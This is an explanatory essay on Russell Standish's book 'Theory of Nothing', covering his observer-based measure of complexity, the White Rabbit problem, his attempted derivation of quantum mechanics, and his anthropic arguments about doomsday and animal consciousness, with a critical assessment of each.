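# Russell Standish on anthropic reasoning and observer selection in "Theory of Nothing"

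## Who Russell Standish is and the ideas his book starts from

Russell K. Standish is an Australian physicist and programmer who wrote *Theory of Nothing* (2006), a book about why the world looks as it does to the people in it. He starts from the proposal that every possible world exists. He argues that the collection of all possible worlds contains no information, so the order people see must come from somewhere else. He looks for its source in the properties something must have to observe anything at all. Drawing inferences from the fact that observers exist is called anthropic reasoning. The physicist Brandon Carter coined the term "anthropic principle" in 1974, and cosmologists and philosophers have argued over it since.

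### Career and the Everything list

Standish studied physics and mathematics at the University of Western Australia and earned a doctorate at the Australian National University in 1990. His thesis was in statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that derives the behaviour of gases and fluids from the motion of their particles. This training influenced the book, where his formula for complexity has nearly the same form as the statistical formula for entropy.

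Standish has spent most of his working life in computing. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists posts at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) from 1993 on. From 1997 to 2005 he directed its High Performance Computing Support Unit, a small team that ran the large computers UNSW researchers used. He was an adjunct associate professor of mathematics there from 2002 to 2009 and a visiting professor until 2015, the last university post he lists. Since 2006 he has run a consultancy, High Performance Coders, alongside jobs as a software engineer, most recently at Rapiscan, where he worked on software for X-ray scanning machines until 2024. He still studies complexity, the subject that opens his book. In one 2025 paper, which he has submitted to a journal, he examines whether a quantity called star complexity can serve as a proxy for the information-based complexity of networks.

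He has researched fluids, economics and artificial life (the study of evolution inside computer programs). His interest in the observer came from his work on artificial life. In *The importance of the observer in science*, Standish (2005) describes his aim as understanding how evolution keeps generating complexity and novelty. Measuring whether complexity is growing requires knowing what complexity is, and he found the concept unclear. He blamed this on the habit of leaving the observer out of scientific descriptions.

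The other half of the book, on all possible worlds, developed on the "everything" mailing list, which the programmer Wei Dai announced on 15 January 1998. Dai (1998), in *ANNOUNCE*, invited people to discuss the idea that all possible universes exist, and proposed questions such as what probability a person should give to being in one universe or another, and why the future seems more random than the past. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had already written a paper about the set of all possible computations, and the physicist Max Tegmark had written one about the set of all mathematical structures. Earlier on the day of the announcement, Dai (1998) had remarked in another message that the two papers were similar and complementary, although neither cited the other. Those who joined the list over the years included Hal Finney, a developer of cryptographic software, and the AI researcher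 Ben Goertzel. People were still posting in November 2020, when Mindey I. (2020), in *A universe where everything exists?*, asked whether such a universe would be larger than the set of all possible universes or the same set.

Standish (1999) brought his main idea to the list that November in *White Rabbits and QM*, where he asked members to criticize what he called his "much hyped paper". The paper argued that an observer should expect a simple world and, with some assumptions about consciousness, a quantum-mechanical one. *Foundations of Physics Letters* published a version in 2004, and the book builds on it. By then the list's discussions had become technical and relied heavily on earlier ones. Members wanted a summary, but none of them had time to write it. Standish meant the book to provide one and to place the ideas in the wider philosophical literature.

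### What the book claims, and who has read it

"Theory of Nothing" starts from the assumptions that everything exists and that the reality we observe must be compatible with our existence in it. The title comes from the remark that the more a theory includes, the less it can predict without extra assumptions, so a theory that includes everything ought to predict nothing. Standish's central claim is that the second assumption overcomes this problem. The set of all descriptions is perfectly symmetric, in that swapping the 0s and 1s throughout leaves the set unchanged. An observer who reads even one bit finds a definite 0 or 1, which breaks the symmetry from that observer's position. This symmetry breaking supplies the particular facts, and the requirement that observers fit into what they observe limits which facts can occur. Standish holds that together they explain everything anyone sees.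 Physics and psychology would then depend equally on each other.

That is a large claim for a book with a small readership. Standish published it through BookSurge, a print-on-demand company, and gives the electronic version away free. There is also a Swedish translation. Journals and newspapers seem to have taken little notice of the book, and the easiest responses to find are from ordinary readers. One Goodreads reviewer in 2023 likened it to Tegmark's work, with more computer science. Another, in 2025, found the mathematics hard to follow at times but was glad that Standish had not hidden it. So members of one mailing list have long debated the arguments, while specialists outside it have examined them comparatively little.

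### Complexity depends on who is looking

Simple measures of complexity tend to fail, and Standish (2008) discusses several in *Concept and Definition of Complexity*. Counting parts makes a car more complex than a bicycle, which seems right, but it also makes a heap of sand more complex than either. Counting only distinct parts solves that problem but makes a shopping list as complex as a Shakespeare play, since both use the same 26 letters.

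Standish counts descriptions. A description is a string of bits, and an observer is whatever attaches meanings to such strings. Two strings are equivalent, for a given observer, when the observer gives them the same meaning. There are 2^L strings of length L. If w of them share a meaning, the complexity of that meaning in bits is

C = L − log₂(w)

The formula comes from Claude Shannon's information theory, in which a message with probability p carries −log₂(p) bits. A string chosen at random has the right meaning with probability w/2^L. Substituting this for p gives L − log₂(w) bits.

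Suppose an observer reads only the first five bits of a 20-bit string, and 10110 means "cat". The remaining 15 bits can be anything, so w = 2^15 = 32,768 of the 1,048,576 possible strings mean "cat", and C = 20 − 15 = 5, the number of bits needed to specify that meaning. C stays the same for longer strings. With L = 30, for example, w grows to 2^25 and C is still 5. For this reason, Standish (2001), in *On Complexity and Emergence*, defines complexity as the value the formula approaches as the strings grow without limit.

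The value of w depends on the observer. In *Romeo and Juliet*, Juliet says that her ears have not yet drunk a hundred words of Romeo's. Standish suggests that if "heard" replaced "drunk", the average theatregoer would not notice, though an actor who has played the scene many times might. The theatregoer therefore accepts more texts as the play than the actor does, which makes the play less complex to the theatregoer, by one bit for every doubling of w. The observer's resources also matter. A tide table and Newton's equations for the Earth, Moon and Sun contain the same information in principle, but they are not equivalent to a sailor with five minutes and a pencil. Standish argues that the table has greater complexity for that sailor.

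The main rival measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that makes a given computer print the string. Random strings score highest, because no program for a random string is shorter than one that lists it. The physicist Murray Gell-Mann objected that a random string ought to score lowest, since it tells us nothing. Standish's formula allows for both views because its result depends on the observer. If the observer is a computer, which treats two programs as equivalent when they print the same thing, C agrees with Kolmogorov's value to within a constant. To a human observer, however, most random strings look much the same. If a person can recognise 1,000 patterned strings among the million or so of length 20 and lumps the rest together as noise, then w = 1,047,576, and the complexity of "noise" is about 0.0014 bits, compared with around 20 for the computer.

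A side effect of this fix is that the formula gives sensible answers only if the observer classifies strings sensibly. An observer who puts a string of 20 zeros in a class of its own gets w = 1 and C = 20, the maximum, though hardly anyone would call that string complex. Standish met the problem in his work on networks. In the 2008 chapter he calls it a "perverse result" that abstract networks with a regular pattern score high on his measure, and that the network in which every point connects to every other scores highest. He proposes compressing the descriptions first, but concedes that nobody knows an efficient way to compute the result.

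If the class contains every string, then w = 2^L and C = 0 whatever categories the observer uses, since no string falls outside the class. This is the "nothing" of the title. In *Why Occam's Razor*, Standish (2004) calls the set of all infinitely long bit strings equivalent to Nothing, and in the 2005 paper he puts the assumption that they all exist on a par with the assumption that nothing does. Similarly, a reader needs a catalogue number to request one particular book from a library, but not to request the whole library. Standish gives every string equal weight because an uneven weighting would need its own description, which would add information. The choice of bit strings as raw material is less neutral. He acknowledges that one could start instead with all mathematical systems or all computations, and C = 0 is not a reason to prefer one of these starting points.

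### Emergence

Emergence is the appearance in a system of something that its specification does not mention. Standish explains it using two languages. A microlanguage describes the system at its most detailed level, and a macrolanguage describes it in terms an observer finds useful. A phenomenon is emergent when it is a basic concept of the macrolanguage that nobody can express in the microlanguage.

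His best example is the second law of thermodynamics, which says that the entropy of a closed system never decreases. In the microlanguage, a gas is a collection of particles obeying Newton's laws, which work equally well in either direction of time. If every velocity were reversed, the gas would retrace its path. In the macrolanguage, the gas has a temperature and a density, and it moves only towards higher entropy. This direction appears when a physicist treats all the arrangements of particles that have the same temperature and density as a single state. Some states contain vastly more arrangements than others, so a gas passing from one arrangement to the next will almost always move into states with more arrangements. Ludwig Boltzmann's formula for entropy, S = k ln W, counts the arrangements W in a state (k is a constant that fixes the units). Standish calls the same count w, but it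 enters his measure of information with the opposite sign, so a large class has high entropy and low information. The second law follows from the physicist's grouping, which is not part of Newton's laws, and it follows strictly only for an infinitely large gas.

Standish makes the same point with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to the state of their neighbours. Small patterns called gliders travel diagonally across the grid. The rules are written in terms of cells and neighbours, with no term for a glider, which may sit anywhere and point in any of four directions. Someone who has spotted a glider can predict where it will go without running the grid, but not what happens when two collide. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen denied that this is real emergence, because a glider is only a complicated combination of simple machines. Standish replies that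 Rosen demands perfect models, while science makes do with ones that take little effort to use and are mostly right. A critic could go further than Rosen and say that a long enough list of cell patterns would define "glider" in the microlanguage after all. Standish's claim would then have to rest on the choice of which patterns go on the list, which the rules leave to the observer.

### Whether this makes science subjective

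Standish argues that complexity and emergence can depend on an observer without being matters of taste, because observers who communicate already share a framework. To discuss something, they must divide it up in much the same way, by convention if necessary, and complexity has a definite value within that shared division. Biologists, for example, mostly agree on what counts as a species. For entropy, the agreement is complete. Standish cites K. G. and J. Denbigh, who pointed out that two people who choose the same quantities to describe a gas will compute the same entropy. He accepts that complexity is meaningless where observers cannot agree on categories.

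The Denbighs' reply shows that observers who pick the same variables will agree, which is weaker than showing that the result doesn't depend on the observer. The difference hardly matters for a gas. It matters more for the whole universe, because there Standish wants conclusions that hold for any observer.

### The anthropic principle, self-sampling and measure

Standish defines the anthropic principle as the rule that the reality we observe must be consistent with our presence in it as observers. Bostrom (2002), in *Anthropic Principles*, counted more than thirty principles under that name and found the useful ones close to tautologies, though a tautology can still help explain things. Standish agrees that the rule is trivial for anyone who believes in a solid world that exists independently of observers. But he starts from appearances, so he has to ask why we do not spend our lives dreaming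 of a world that has nothing to do with us. He conjectures that consciousness requires self-awareness and that an observer must therefore find itself inside what it observes. He needs some such basis for the principle because, without it, his argument for simplicity would predict a world too simple to contain life.

Bostrom regards such principles as special cases of the self-sampling assumption, which is that you should reason as if you were a random sample from all observers. If nine observers in ten live around dim stars, then before looking up you should think there is a 90 per cent chance that your star is dim. Some members of the Everything list, including Dai (2002) in *self-sampling assumption is incorrect*, rejected the rule outright.

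"All observers" also has to be defined, and the set of observers it covers is called the reference class. Including or excluding infants, animals or machines changes the proportions and therefore the conclusion. Dai (2001), in *no need for anthropic reasoning*, called the choice of class a serious problem and suggested doing without anthropic reasoning.

Proportions are hard to define when there are infinitely many worlds, because as many infinite strings begin with 10110 as there are infinite strings in total. A measure solves this problem by giving weights to sets of strings instead of counting their members. With equal weighting, the strings that begin with 10110 have 1/32 of the total weight. Because these weights add up to one, they serve as probabilities. Other collections of worlds need other measures, which can give implausible results. Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*,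 considered a measure built on set theory and noticed that it gives zero weight to any universe containing a device that could settle every question in set theory, although such a universe intuitively seems very unlikely rather than impossible.

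## How he derives Occam's razor and quantum mechanics from the observer

Occam's razor is the advice to choose the simplest theory that fits the facts. In physics, the theory chosen this way often explains other facts as well. Newton's theory of gravity is simpler than Ptolemy's Earth-centred model of the heavens, and as Standish pointed out on the Everything list in 1999, it also covers the moons of Jupiter. In *Why Occam's Razor* he tries to explain why simplicity is a good guide. He then adds two assumptions about consciousness and tries to derive the mathematical framework of quantum mechanics.

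### Weighing worlds

Standish starts with all the infinite strings of bits, equally weighted. An observer must reach a meaning after finitely many bits, because an observer that never finished would, he argues, cease to exist. The opening bits that the observer reads form a prefix, and a prefix p that is |p| bits long has weight 2^(−|p|). The weight of a meaning s is the sum over all the prefixes that the observer reads as s:

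P(s) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

In the earlier example, 10110 meant "cat" and had a weight of 1/32. If the observer also reads 0111 as "cat", that adds 1/16, for a total of 3/32. The complexity of "cat" is −log₂ of the total, so it falls from 5 bits to about 3.4. When the observer is a universal computer, one that can run any program, P is the universal prior, a weighting mathematicians already knew.

A world that takes 10 bits to specify has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of 1/1,048,576, so the simpler world has 1,024 times the weight. Standish combines this weighting with the self-sampling assumption and concludes that we should expect to live in one of the simplest worlds that can contain self-aware observers. Such a world would have physical laws, since a few laws take far fewer bits to specify than a list of everything that happens.

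### Tegmark's structures and Schmidhuber's programmer

Max Tegmark holds that every self-consistent mathematical structure exists physically. Jürgen Schmidhuber imagines a "Great Programmer" who runs every possible program on a universal computer, so some of the outputs contain self-aware beings. The choice of computer matters little, because a program written for one will run on another with a translator added at the front. Schmidhuber gets Occam's razor from the limited resources of the computer that generates the worlds. Standish considers assuming such a computer no worse than assuming a final set of equations for physics, but he wants to do without either. In his version, only the observer interprets the strings, and the observer's own limits produce the razor.

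The drawback is that the weights, like complexity, now depend on the observer. They will be roughly the same for all universal computers, but an observer that interprets descriptions in an unusual way could find a strange world simple.

Paddy Leahy raised a similar worry on the list about every theory of this type, that the choice of measure determines the answer. Considering all possible measures doesn't help, because one then needs a measure over the measures, and so on without end. Hal Finney (2005), in *White Rabbit vs. Tegmark*, agreed that the argument for simplicity was "far from iron-clad". But he replied that mathematicians had developed the universal prior as pure mathematics long before anyone used it to explain the universe, so nobody had designed it to give this answer. Standish can add that his equal weighting of the strings needs no description of its own. But he then relies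 on how the observer reads the strings, where others rely on an uneven measure, so he faces Leahy's worry about which observers to consider instead.

Finney also doubted that our universe is as simple as the theory requires. The Game of Life has much simpler rules than our physics and can carry out any computation. Stephen Wolfram, who surveyed many such simple systems, estimated that between one in 100 and one in 100,000 could maintain stable structures with interesting behaviour. Finney therefore predicted that either our universe will turn out to be much simpler than it looks, or very simple universes cannot produce living things. This makes the theory testable in principle, though Finney could not say when anyone would be able to test it.

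Standish also claims that Tegmark's collection fits inside Schmidhuber's, because one can write a structure's axioms as bits and its rules as a program that lists the theorems. Christopher Maloney (1999), in *White Rabbits and QM*, objected that matching the members of two sets does not put one inside the other, any more than matching apples with oranges turns the apples into oranges. Standish answered that his matching preserves structure. In the published paper he restricts the claim to systems whose theorems a program can list, and acknowledges that these are only part of mathematics.

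### The White Rabbit problem

The factor of 1,024 compares one simple world with one complicated world and does not account for how many there are of each. Suppose an observer reads 10 bits of half of all strings and 20 bits of the other half. If every prefix has its own meaning, there are 512 simple worlds and 524,288 complicated ones, and each group has half the total weight, so a random observer is as likely to be in a complicated world as in a simple one.

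The worst case is a world that matches ours until now and then stops behaving as it had before. If every string exists, some strings describe such a world, for example one in which a white rabbit suddenly flies through the window. There seem to be far more ways for a world to change like this than to carry on as before, which leaves unexplained why ours carries on. The philosopher John Leslie called this the failure of induction and used it to dismiss the idea that all possible universes exist. Members of the Everything list came to call it the White Rabbit problem.

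Standish worked out his answer with another list member, Alastair Malcolm, over a few days in July 1999. Standish proposed that a world specified by its first n bits has weight 2^(−n), since "we don't care" about the remaining bits. Malcolm (1999), in *White Rabbits, Measure and Max*, wasn't convinced. He calculated that if our world takes n bits to specify and its contrived lookalikes take about m each, ours outweighs them together only if there are fewer than 2^(m−n) of them. He was especially worried about deviations that nobody would see, such as rabbits under the floorboards or in the Andromeda galaxy, because there could be vast numbers of them.

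Standish replied the next day. He pictured a contrived world as a program like ours with a bug that makes it read on into the bits our program ignores. Such a world has as much weight as ours. But the extra bits are random, so most of the time they produce only noise, and nobody recognises noise as a breakdown of physical law. A flying rabbit needs one particular, very long pattern, because no physical process produced the rabbit and so no shorter description of it exists. Standish guessed that the pattern would take about 10^23 bits, which puts the chance of seeing it at 2^(−10^23). Malcolm had thought that rabbits must eventually predominate, because an infinite string gives them infinitely many chances to appear. He now thought they would not if the number of visibly different rabbits was finite, and wrote that Standish "may just have come up with the solution".

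Malcolm (2000) later put the argument to Leslie in a different form, in *WR/Induction failure problem*. He supposed that our universe needs m axioms and that a copy whose laws suddenly change needs p more. In a longer list of axioms, those p places are taken if the list describes the copy, but are free for axioms about unrelated things if it describes our universe, so many more lists contain our universe than contain the copy. He admitted this was only a rough picture, since one can't change a law just by adding axioms.

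In the 2004 paper Standish adds a reason why observers should ignore noise. Animals have to tell a lion from a lion-shaped rock quickly and from imperfect information, so evolution favours brains that tolerate errors. Artificial neural networks also tolerate errors and can classify a partly corrupted picture, whereas changing one bit of an ordinary program often changes its output completely. Standish turns this tolerance into a condition on observers that every description an observer understands must have around it a set of slightly different descriptions, with more than zero weight, that the observer reads in the same way. The condition also resolves the problem of Malcolm's hidden rabbits, because two strings count as the same world if an observer never notices the difference between them.

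The figure of 10^23 bits is hard to reconcile with Standish's own definition of complexity. People don't inspect molecules, and countless arrangements of molecules look like the same rabbit, which lowers the rabbit's complexity. A convincing picture of a rabbit fits into a megabyte, or 8 million bits. The argument still works with this lower figure, because a probability of 2^(−8,000,000) is negligible. It is weaker against small irregularities, since one that took 20 bits to specify would have a probability of about one in a million. It also doesn't establish how much noise to expect. In his July message, Standish asked what the ratio was of correct programs to buggy ones that still support consciousness, but he doesn't answer this in the paper. If buggy programs are common, the world should be noisy, and he would have to show that it is at least as noisy as his argument predicts.

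Schmidhuber rules out the rabbits differently. In his later work, the computer that generates the worlds has limited resources, so histories that are quick to compute have more weight. Truly random events take a lot of computation, so he predicts that events physicists treat as random, such as the timing of radioactive decays, follow a short program that nobody has found yet. Standish expects no such program, because he holds that every outcome happens to some observer and that each observer experiences the result as chance. Finding the program would be strong evidence for Schmidhuber's view, though failing to find it would be only weak evidence against it.

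### From possibilities to quantum mechanics

Standish starts with many worlds and tries to derive the equations of quantum mechanics, whereas physicists usually start with the equations and then argue about whether the many-worlds interpretation is the right way to understand them. He wants to derive three things that textbooks postulate. The first is that the state of a system can be represented by a vector in a Hilbert space, where vectors can be added and multiplied by complex numbers, and an inner product measures how far two vectors overlap. The second is the Born rule, under which the probability of an outcome is the squared size of the overlap between the state and the vector for that outcome. The third is that the state changes linearly between measurements, so that the sum of two solutions is also a solution.

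Standish assumes the usual rules of sets and probability and adds two properties of consciousness. The first, which the book calls TIME, is that observers experience one state after another. The second, PROJECTION, is that the simple description of our world covers a whole range of possible experiences, each of which some observer has. Since nothing distinguishes these observers beforehand, each seems to have received an experience at random. This idea is related to an argument by the logician Bruno Marchal about copying people. Standish defends PROJECTION by arguing that it lets a very simple process generate very complex experiences, much as Darwinian evolution generates complex organisms.

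Let ψ stand for the range of possibilities at one moment. A measurement divides ψ into parts, one for each outcome, with probabilities that add up to one. Standish writes the selection of a part as a projection operator, here Π, so that Π(a) applied to ψ leaves the possibilities in which the outcome is a. He defines addition by

Π(a) + Π(b) = Π(a or b)

For a die, adding "two" to "four" gives "two or four", and the probabilities add as well: 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3.

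He then assumes that probabilities also add when the outcomes overlap. On a die, "even" and "more than three" each have probability 1/2, so they add up to 1, but the chance of rolling one or the other is only 2/3 because the sum counts four and six twice. Other sums exceed 1 and so can't be probabilities. Standish interprets them as combinations of observers. If *a* observers ask whether outcome *A* has happened and *b* observers ask about *B*, the total weight of those who get a yes is *aP*(*A*) + *bP*(*B*).

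So far a and b are whole numbers. Standish next treats them as a measure over observers' choices of what to look at, and says the most general measures are complex, so a and b should be complex numbers. He explains negative weights with the spin of an electron, which comes out "up" or "down" along any axis measured. Adding the "up" and "down" states for a vertical axis gives one state, and subtracting them gives another. A vertical measurement cannot distinguish these two states, since both come out "up" half the time. A measurement along a suitable horizontal axis always gives "up" for one state and "down" for the other, so the minus sign changes the result for an observer who chooses that axis.

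To turn the collection of weighted possibilities into a Hilbert space, Standish needs an inner product. He defines it as

⟨φ, ξ⟩ = Σ φₐ* ξₐ P(ψₐ)

where φₐ and ξₐ are the weights that two vectors give to outcome a, the asterisk marks the complex conjugate, and P(ψₐ) is the probability of the outcome. An axiom of probability about shrinking sets of outcomes then guarantees that the space has no gaps, which a Hilbert space also requires.

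Standish describes change over time with dψ/dt = Hψ, where H is the rule of change. If observing something doesn't alter the laws, each part ψₐ must follow the same rule as the whole, and he concludes that H is linear. The total probability must also remain 1, which makes H equal to i (the square root of −1) times a Hermitian operator, the kind that represents energy in quantum mechanics. The result is the general form of Schrödinger's equation. He assumes continuous time to match the usual theory, but says a version with discrete steps works too.

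### How much he has derived

The interpretation in terms of groups of observers makes it reasonable to add overlapping outcomes, though this step looks like the weak point. If 100 people bet that a die will land on an even number and 100 bet that it will land on more than three, the expected number of winners is 100, whether or not the bets overlap. But since this works for ordinary dice, it can't be the source of anything specifically quantum. The projections can't be the source either, because under Standish's rules they give the same result in any order. In quantum mechanics the order often matters. For example, measuring vertical spin and then horizontal spin is different from measuring them in the reverse order.

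Everything specifically quantum therefore has to come in with the complex weights, and the argument for them is thin. The weights began as numbers of observers, and there cannot be −1 observers or i observers. The electron example shows that minus signs are useful in quantum mechanics, but it relies on quantum mechanics for how spin behaves. The appeal to generality doesn't single out complex numbers either, since Standish acknowledges in section 4.5 of the book that spectral measures, which assign operators rather than numbers to sets, are more general still. He would need a reason to stop at complex numbers, and other researchers have looked for one. Scott Aaronson, in *Why Quantum Mechanics?*, mentions arguments for complex numbers over real numbers and quaternions (a four-part extension of the complex numbers), as well as derivations of quantum theory from axioms by Lucien Hardy and by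 Giulio Chiribella and colleagues.

Standish's derivation yields the Born rule mainly because he builds the rule into his definitions. For an outcome with probability 0.36, his definition gives the vector a length of √0.36 = 0.6. Rescaling the vector to length one makes its overlap with ψ equal to 0.36/0.6 = 0.6, and squaring the overlap returns 0.36. The same steps would work for any set of probabilities, including those of a loaded die. The Born rule is substantive because a single inner product gives the right probabilities for every possible measurement, of horizontal spin as well as vertical. Standish constructs his inner product from the outcomes of one measurement and does not prove that another measurement would lead to the same inner product.

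Andrew Gleason's theorem comes closer. It assumes the Hilbert space and shows that, in three or more dimensions, the Born rule is the only consistent way to assign probabilities to outcomes, provided that an outcome's probability doesn't depend on which other outcomes one measures alongside it. Randall (2014), who also starts from algorithms and information, relies on this theorem and argues that its condition is harmless in his framework. Standish could do the same, but he would first need an independent argument for the complex Hilbert space.

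The argument for linear change has better outside support. Steven Weinberg tried to construct a nonlinear version of quantum mechanics and had great difficulty making it respect causality. Standish suggests that nonlinear terms would mix up the separate outcomes over time. Weinberg's difficulty shows that linearity is hard to give up once the rest of quantum mechanics is in place, but not that every observer must find it. The last step also has a gap, because Standish requires the total probability to stay at 1 for the single state ψ, while his conclusion about H follows only if it stays at 1 for every state.

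Standish acknowledges that he has not derived the correspondence principle, which physicists use to translate position and momentum into operators, and he refers readers to work by Victor Stenger that bases it on symmetries. The derivation also leaves open which H applies to our world, so it does not determine which particles exist or what forces act between them. Even if every step held, Standish would have derived only the framework that all quantum theories share. In his 1999 draft, he described quantum mechanics as "the most general linear theory" that satisfies the anthropic principle. By 2004 he claimed to derive the linearity too.

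### Other routes from the observer to physics

Others have tried to derive physics from observation in different ways. Roy Frieden uses Fisher information, which measures how precisely data can pin down an unknown quantity. He derives particular equations, including Schrödinger's, by finding where the difference between the information in the data and the information in the thing observed stops changing. This takes him further into physics than Standish, but in each case he has to supply an expression for the information in the thing observed. Marchal assumes that a mind is a computer program and uses modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility, to study what such a program can prove about itself. His rules for observations resemble the logic of quantum propositions, which is still a long way from a Hilbert space with probabilities. The physicist Markus Müller, in *Law without law*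 (2020), starts with an observer's present state and postulates only that universal induction, a method of prediction based on algorithms, fixes the chances of what the observer sees next. He proves that there will then appear to observers to be an external world with simple, computable, probabilistic laws. This is close to Standish's argument for Occam's razor, but Müller backs it with theorems. He is more cautious than Standish about quantum mechanics, suggesting only that his approach might explain why correlations between distant particles can be too strong for ordinary local causes and why they can't be used to send messages.

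Müller has also worked on the Born rule more directly, arguing with Lluís Masanes and Thomas Galley in 2019 that the rules for measurement follow from the rest of quantum mechanics if experimenters can work out a system's state from enough measurements. *The measurement postulates of quantum mechanics are not redundant* (2025), a reply to that argument, contains explicit alternative rules that satisfy all of its assumptions but differ from the quantum ones. If the reply is right, someone who accepted Standish's Hilbert space and linear evolution would still need further assumptions about measurement to derive the Born rule.

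## Reasoning as a random observer about extinction, animal minds and survival

Standish uses the self-sampling assumption in his argument for Occam's razor to work out which kind of world an observer should expect. He also applies it within our own world to ask how many people are still to be born, which animals are conscious, and whether a person's experience has to end. His answers about births and animals depend only on this assumption, not on quantum mechanics.

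### The Doomsday Argument

If everyone who will ever live is numbered in order of birth, from 1 to N, and you are a random member of this list, there is a 95 per cent chance that you are not in the first 5 per cent. In that case, your birth number n is greater than 0.05N, so N is less than 20n. About 100 billion people have been born so far, which limits the total to 2 trillion. The astrophysicist Richard Gott published this version in 1993. Brandon Carter and John Leslie had each found the argument independently, according to *The Quantum Doomsday Argument*. In *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom calls the result shocking because the premises look too weak to support it.

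How long humanity has left depends on how fast people are born. There is an even chance that you are in the second half of all the people who will ever be born, in which case fewer than 100 billion births remain. That many births would take about 770 years at 130 million a year, or about 140 years if annual births grew by 2 per cent a year. In Appendix B of the book, Standish considers how the population might change. In his worst case, where growth continues until a collapse, humanity has just over a century left, compared with Bostrom's figure of 1,200 years. Annual births have fallen since the early 2010s, so the worst case now looks less likely than it did in 2006.

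The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objected in 2024 that Gott's argument ignores what we know about population trends. Past growth is evidence for a future with many more people, but we also have reasons to expect growth to stop, and Schwarz finds it hard to say how to weigh all this evidence together.

Standish discusses four ways to escape the conclusion. If there are infinitely many observers, no birth number marks off the first 5 per cent, so the calculation is impossible. Including aliens in the reference class would weaken the argument. Suppose either 200 billion or 200 trillion humans will ever live. If the class contains only humans, your birth number is 1,000 times as likely under the smaller total. Adding 10^18 aliens lowers that ratio to about 1.0002, so you can infer almost nothing about humanity's future from your birth number.

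Another reply to the doomsday argument is that, if there are many worlds, humanity has long futures as well as short ones. This seems less helpful, because the question remains of how much of the total weight belongs to the short futures. *The Quantum Doomsday Argument* treats the issue as a puzzle about why it should be reasonable to spread belief evenly over possible positions in an ordinary world but not in a branching one.

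Human births might also stop because posthumans or machines replace us. If these successors are outside the reference class, the argument implies an end to human births but not a catastrophe. Standish points out that machines outside the class could not be conscious, since he puts every conscious observer in it. A world with only such machines would have no conscious minds left. He prefers a future in which minds merge into a few superintelligent ones, which could last a long time while adding very little to the number of births. This depends on sampling births, because someone who sampled moments of experience should expect to be one of those long-lived minds already.

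### How he gets from body mass to consciousness

The Doomsday Argument predicts the size of a given reference class. In *Ants are not Conscious*, Standish (2008) instead uses known population sizes to ask which animals can be in the class. Ants make up an estimated 15 to 20 per cent of the total mass of land animals, and a suburban garden can hold as many ants as a city holds people. If ants were conscious, a randomly chosen conscious animal would be far more likely to be an ant than a person.

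One objection is that the same reasoning seems to show that Chinese people are not conscious. China has about 50 times as many people as Australia, so Standish should be surprised that he was born in Australia. He answers that only about a fifth of all people are Chinese, so it is not surprising to be born elsewhere. He then asks what size of country a random person should expect to be born in. In the book he uses a 1/x law, under which the number of countries with population x is proportional to 1/x. Larger countries are rarer in exact proportion to their population, so no size is favoured.

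The paper replaces this law with a lognormal distribution, after the network scientist Aaron Clauset pointed out that it fits better:

p(x) = (C/x) exp(−(ln x − μ)²/2σ²)

With μ = 14.8 and σ = 2.5, the population data are about 10^11 times as likely under this distribution as under the 1/x law. To count people instead of countries, Standish multiplies the distribution by x, the country's population. This cancels the 1/x factor and leaves a curve that peaks at e^14.8, or about 2.7 million people. He concludes that a person is more likely to be in a country like Kuwait or Estonia than in India or China.

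That is true only if one compares equally wide ranges of population, such as 2 to 3 million with 1,300 to 1,301 million. By Standish's figures, India and China together had about 2.4 billion people, other countries with more than 10 million had about 3.6 billion, and all the smaller countries combined had roughly half a billion. A random person was therefore almost five times as likely to be Indian or Chinese as to come from one of the smaller countries. His simpler answer is better. Supposing that Chinese people were not conscious would raise the chance of being Australian by only a quarter, far too little to outweigh the evidence that they are conscious. For small animals, the corresponding factor is in the tens of thousands.

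Ants are a whole family of species, so comparing them with the single species *Homo sapiens* depends on how biologists classify animals. Standish avoids this by asking what body mass a random conscious animal should expect to have. He begins with Damuth's law, which states that the population density of a species is proportional to m^(−3/4), where m is its body mass. A species 10,000 times as heavy as another is therefore about 1,000 times as sparse. To get the number of individual animals of each mass, P(m), he multiplies by the number of species of that mass, S(m):

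P(m) ∝ S(m) m^(−3/4)

The ecologist Evan Siemann and colleagues had found, in a study of grassland insects, that S(m) is proportional to the square root of P(m). Substituting this gives

P(m) ∝ P(m)^(1/2) m^(−3/4)

Dividing both sides by P(m)^(1/2) and squaring gives P(m) ∝ m^(−3/2), so small animals far outnumber large ones. If m₀ is the mass of the smallest conscious animal, the share of conscious animals heavier than M is (M/m₀)^(−1/2).

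Standish sets M at 10 kg, which nearly all people exceed. For m₀ he first uses 1 microgram, about the mass of the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which is a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. M is then 10^10 times m₀, and the chance of weighing more than 10 kg is one in 100,000.

A small chance of the observation given the hypothesis is not the same as a small chance of the hypothesis given the observation. Confusing the two is known as the prosecutor's fallacy. To avoid it, Standish uses Bayes' theorem. Let A be the hypothesis that all animals down to mass m₀ are conscious, and B the observation that you weigh more than 10 kg. Then

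p(A|B) = p(B|A) p(A) / p(B)

He sets p(A), the initial probability of A, to 1, the value most favourable to A. He can't calculate p(B) without knowing which animals are conscious, so he borrows Gott's reasoning. With confidence c, a random observer is not among the heaviest fraction 1 − c of all observers, so p(B) is greater than 1 − c. The probability of A is then less than p(B|A)/(1 − c). Setting this limit equal to 1 − c, the doubt that remains at confidence c, gives (1 − c)² = p(B|A), or

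c = 1 − √p(B|A)

| Animals assumed conscious | Smallest mass | Chance of exceeding 10 kg | Confidence that the assumption is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nematodes and everything heavier | 1 microgram | 10^(−5) | 99.7% |
| Ants and everything heavier | about 100 micrograms | 10^(−4) | 99% |
| All mammals | 2 g (pygmy shrew) | about 0.014 | about 90% |

Standish doesn't count 90 per cent as statistically significant, so he draws no conclusion about mammals, but he does conclude that the vast majority of the animal kingdom is probably not conscious.

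### Where the ant argument is weak

The starting value p(A) = 1 can't be taken literally, because someone certain of A would have to set p(B) equal to p(B|A), and p(A|B) would still be 1. The formula gives only an upper limit, and p(B) depends on the probability one gives to A. Stating an alternative to A fixes this. Suppose that if A is false, a random conscious animal has a 10 per cent chance of weighing more than 10 kg. Someone who began 99 per cent sure of A should then end up about 1 per cent sure, and someone who began 99.99 per cent sure should end up about 50 per cent sure. So if the sampling rule is right, the argument should persuade anyone who isn't already almost certain of A.

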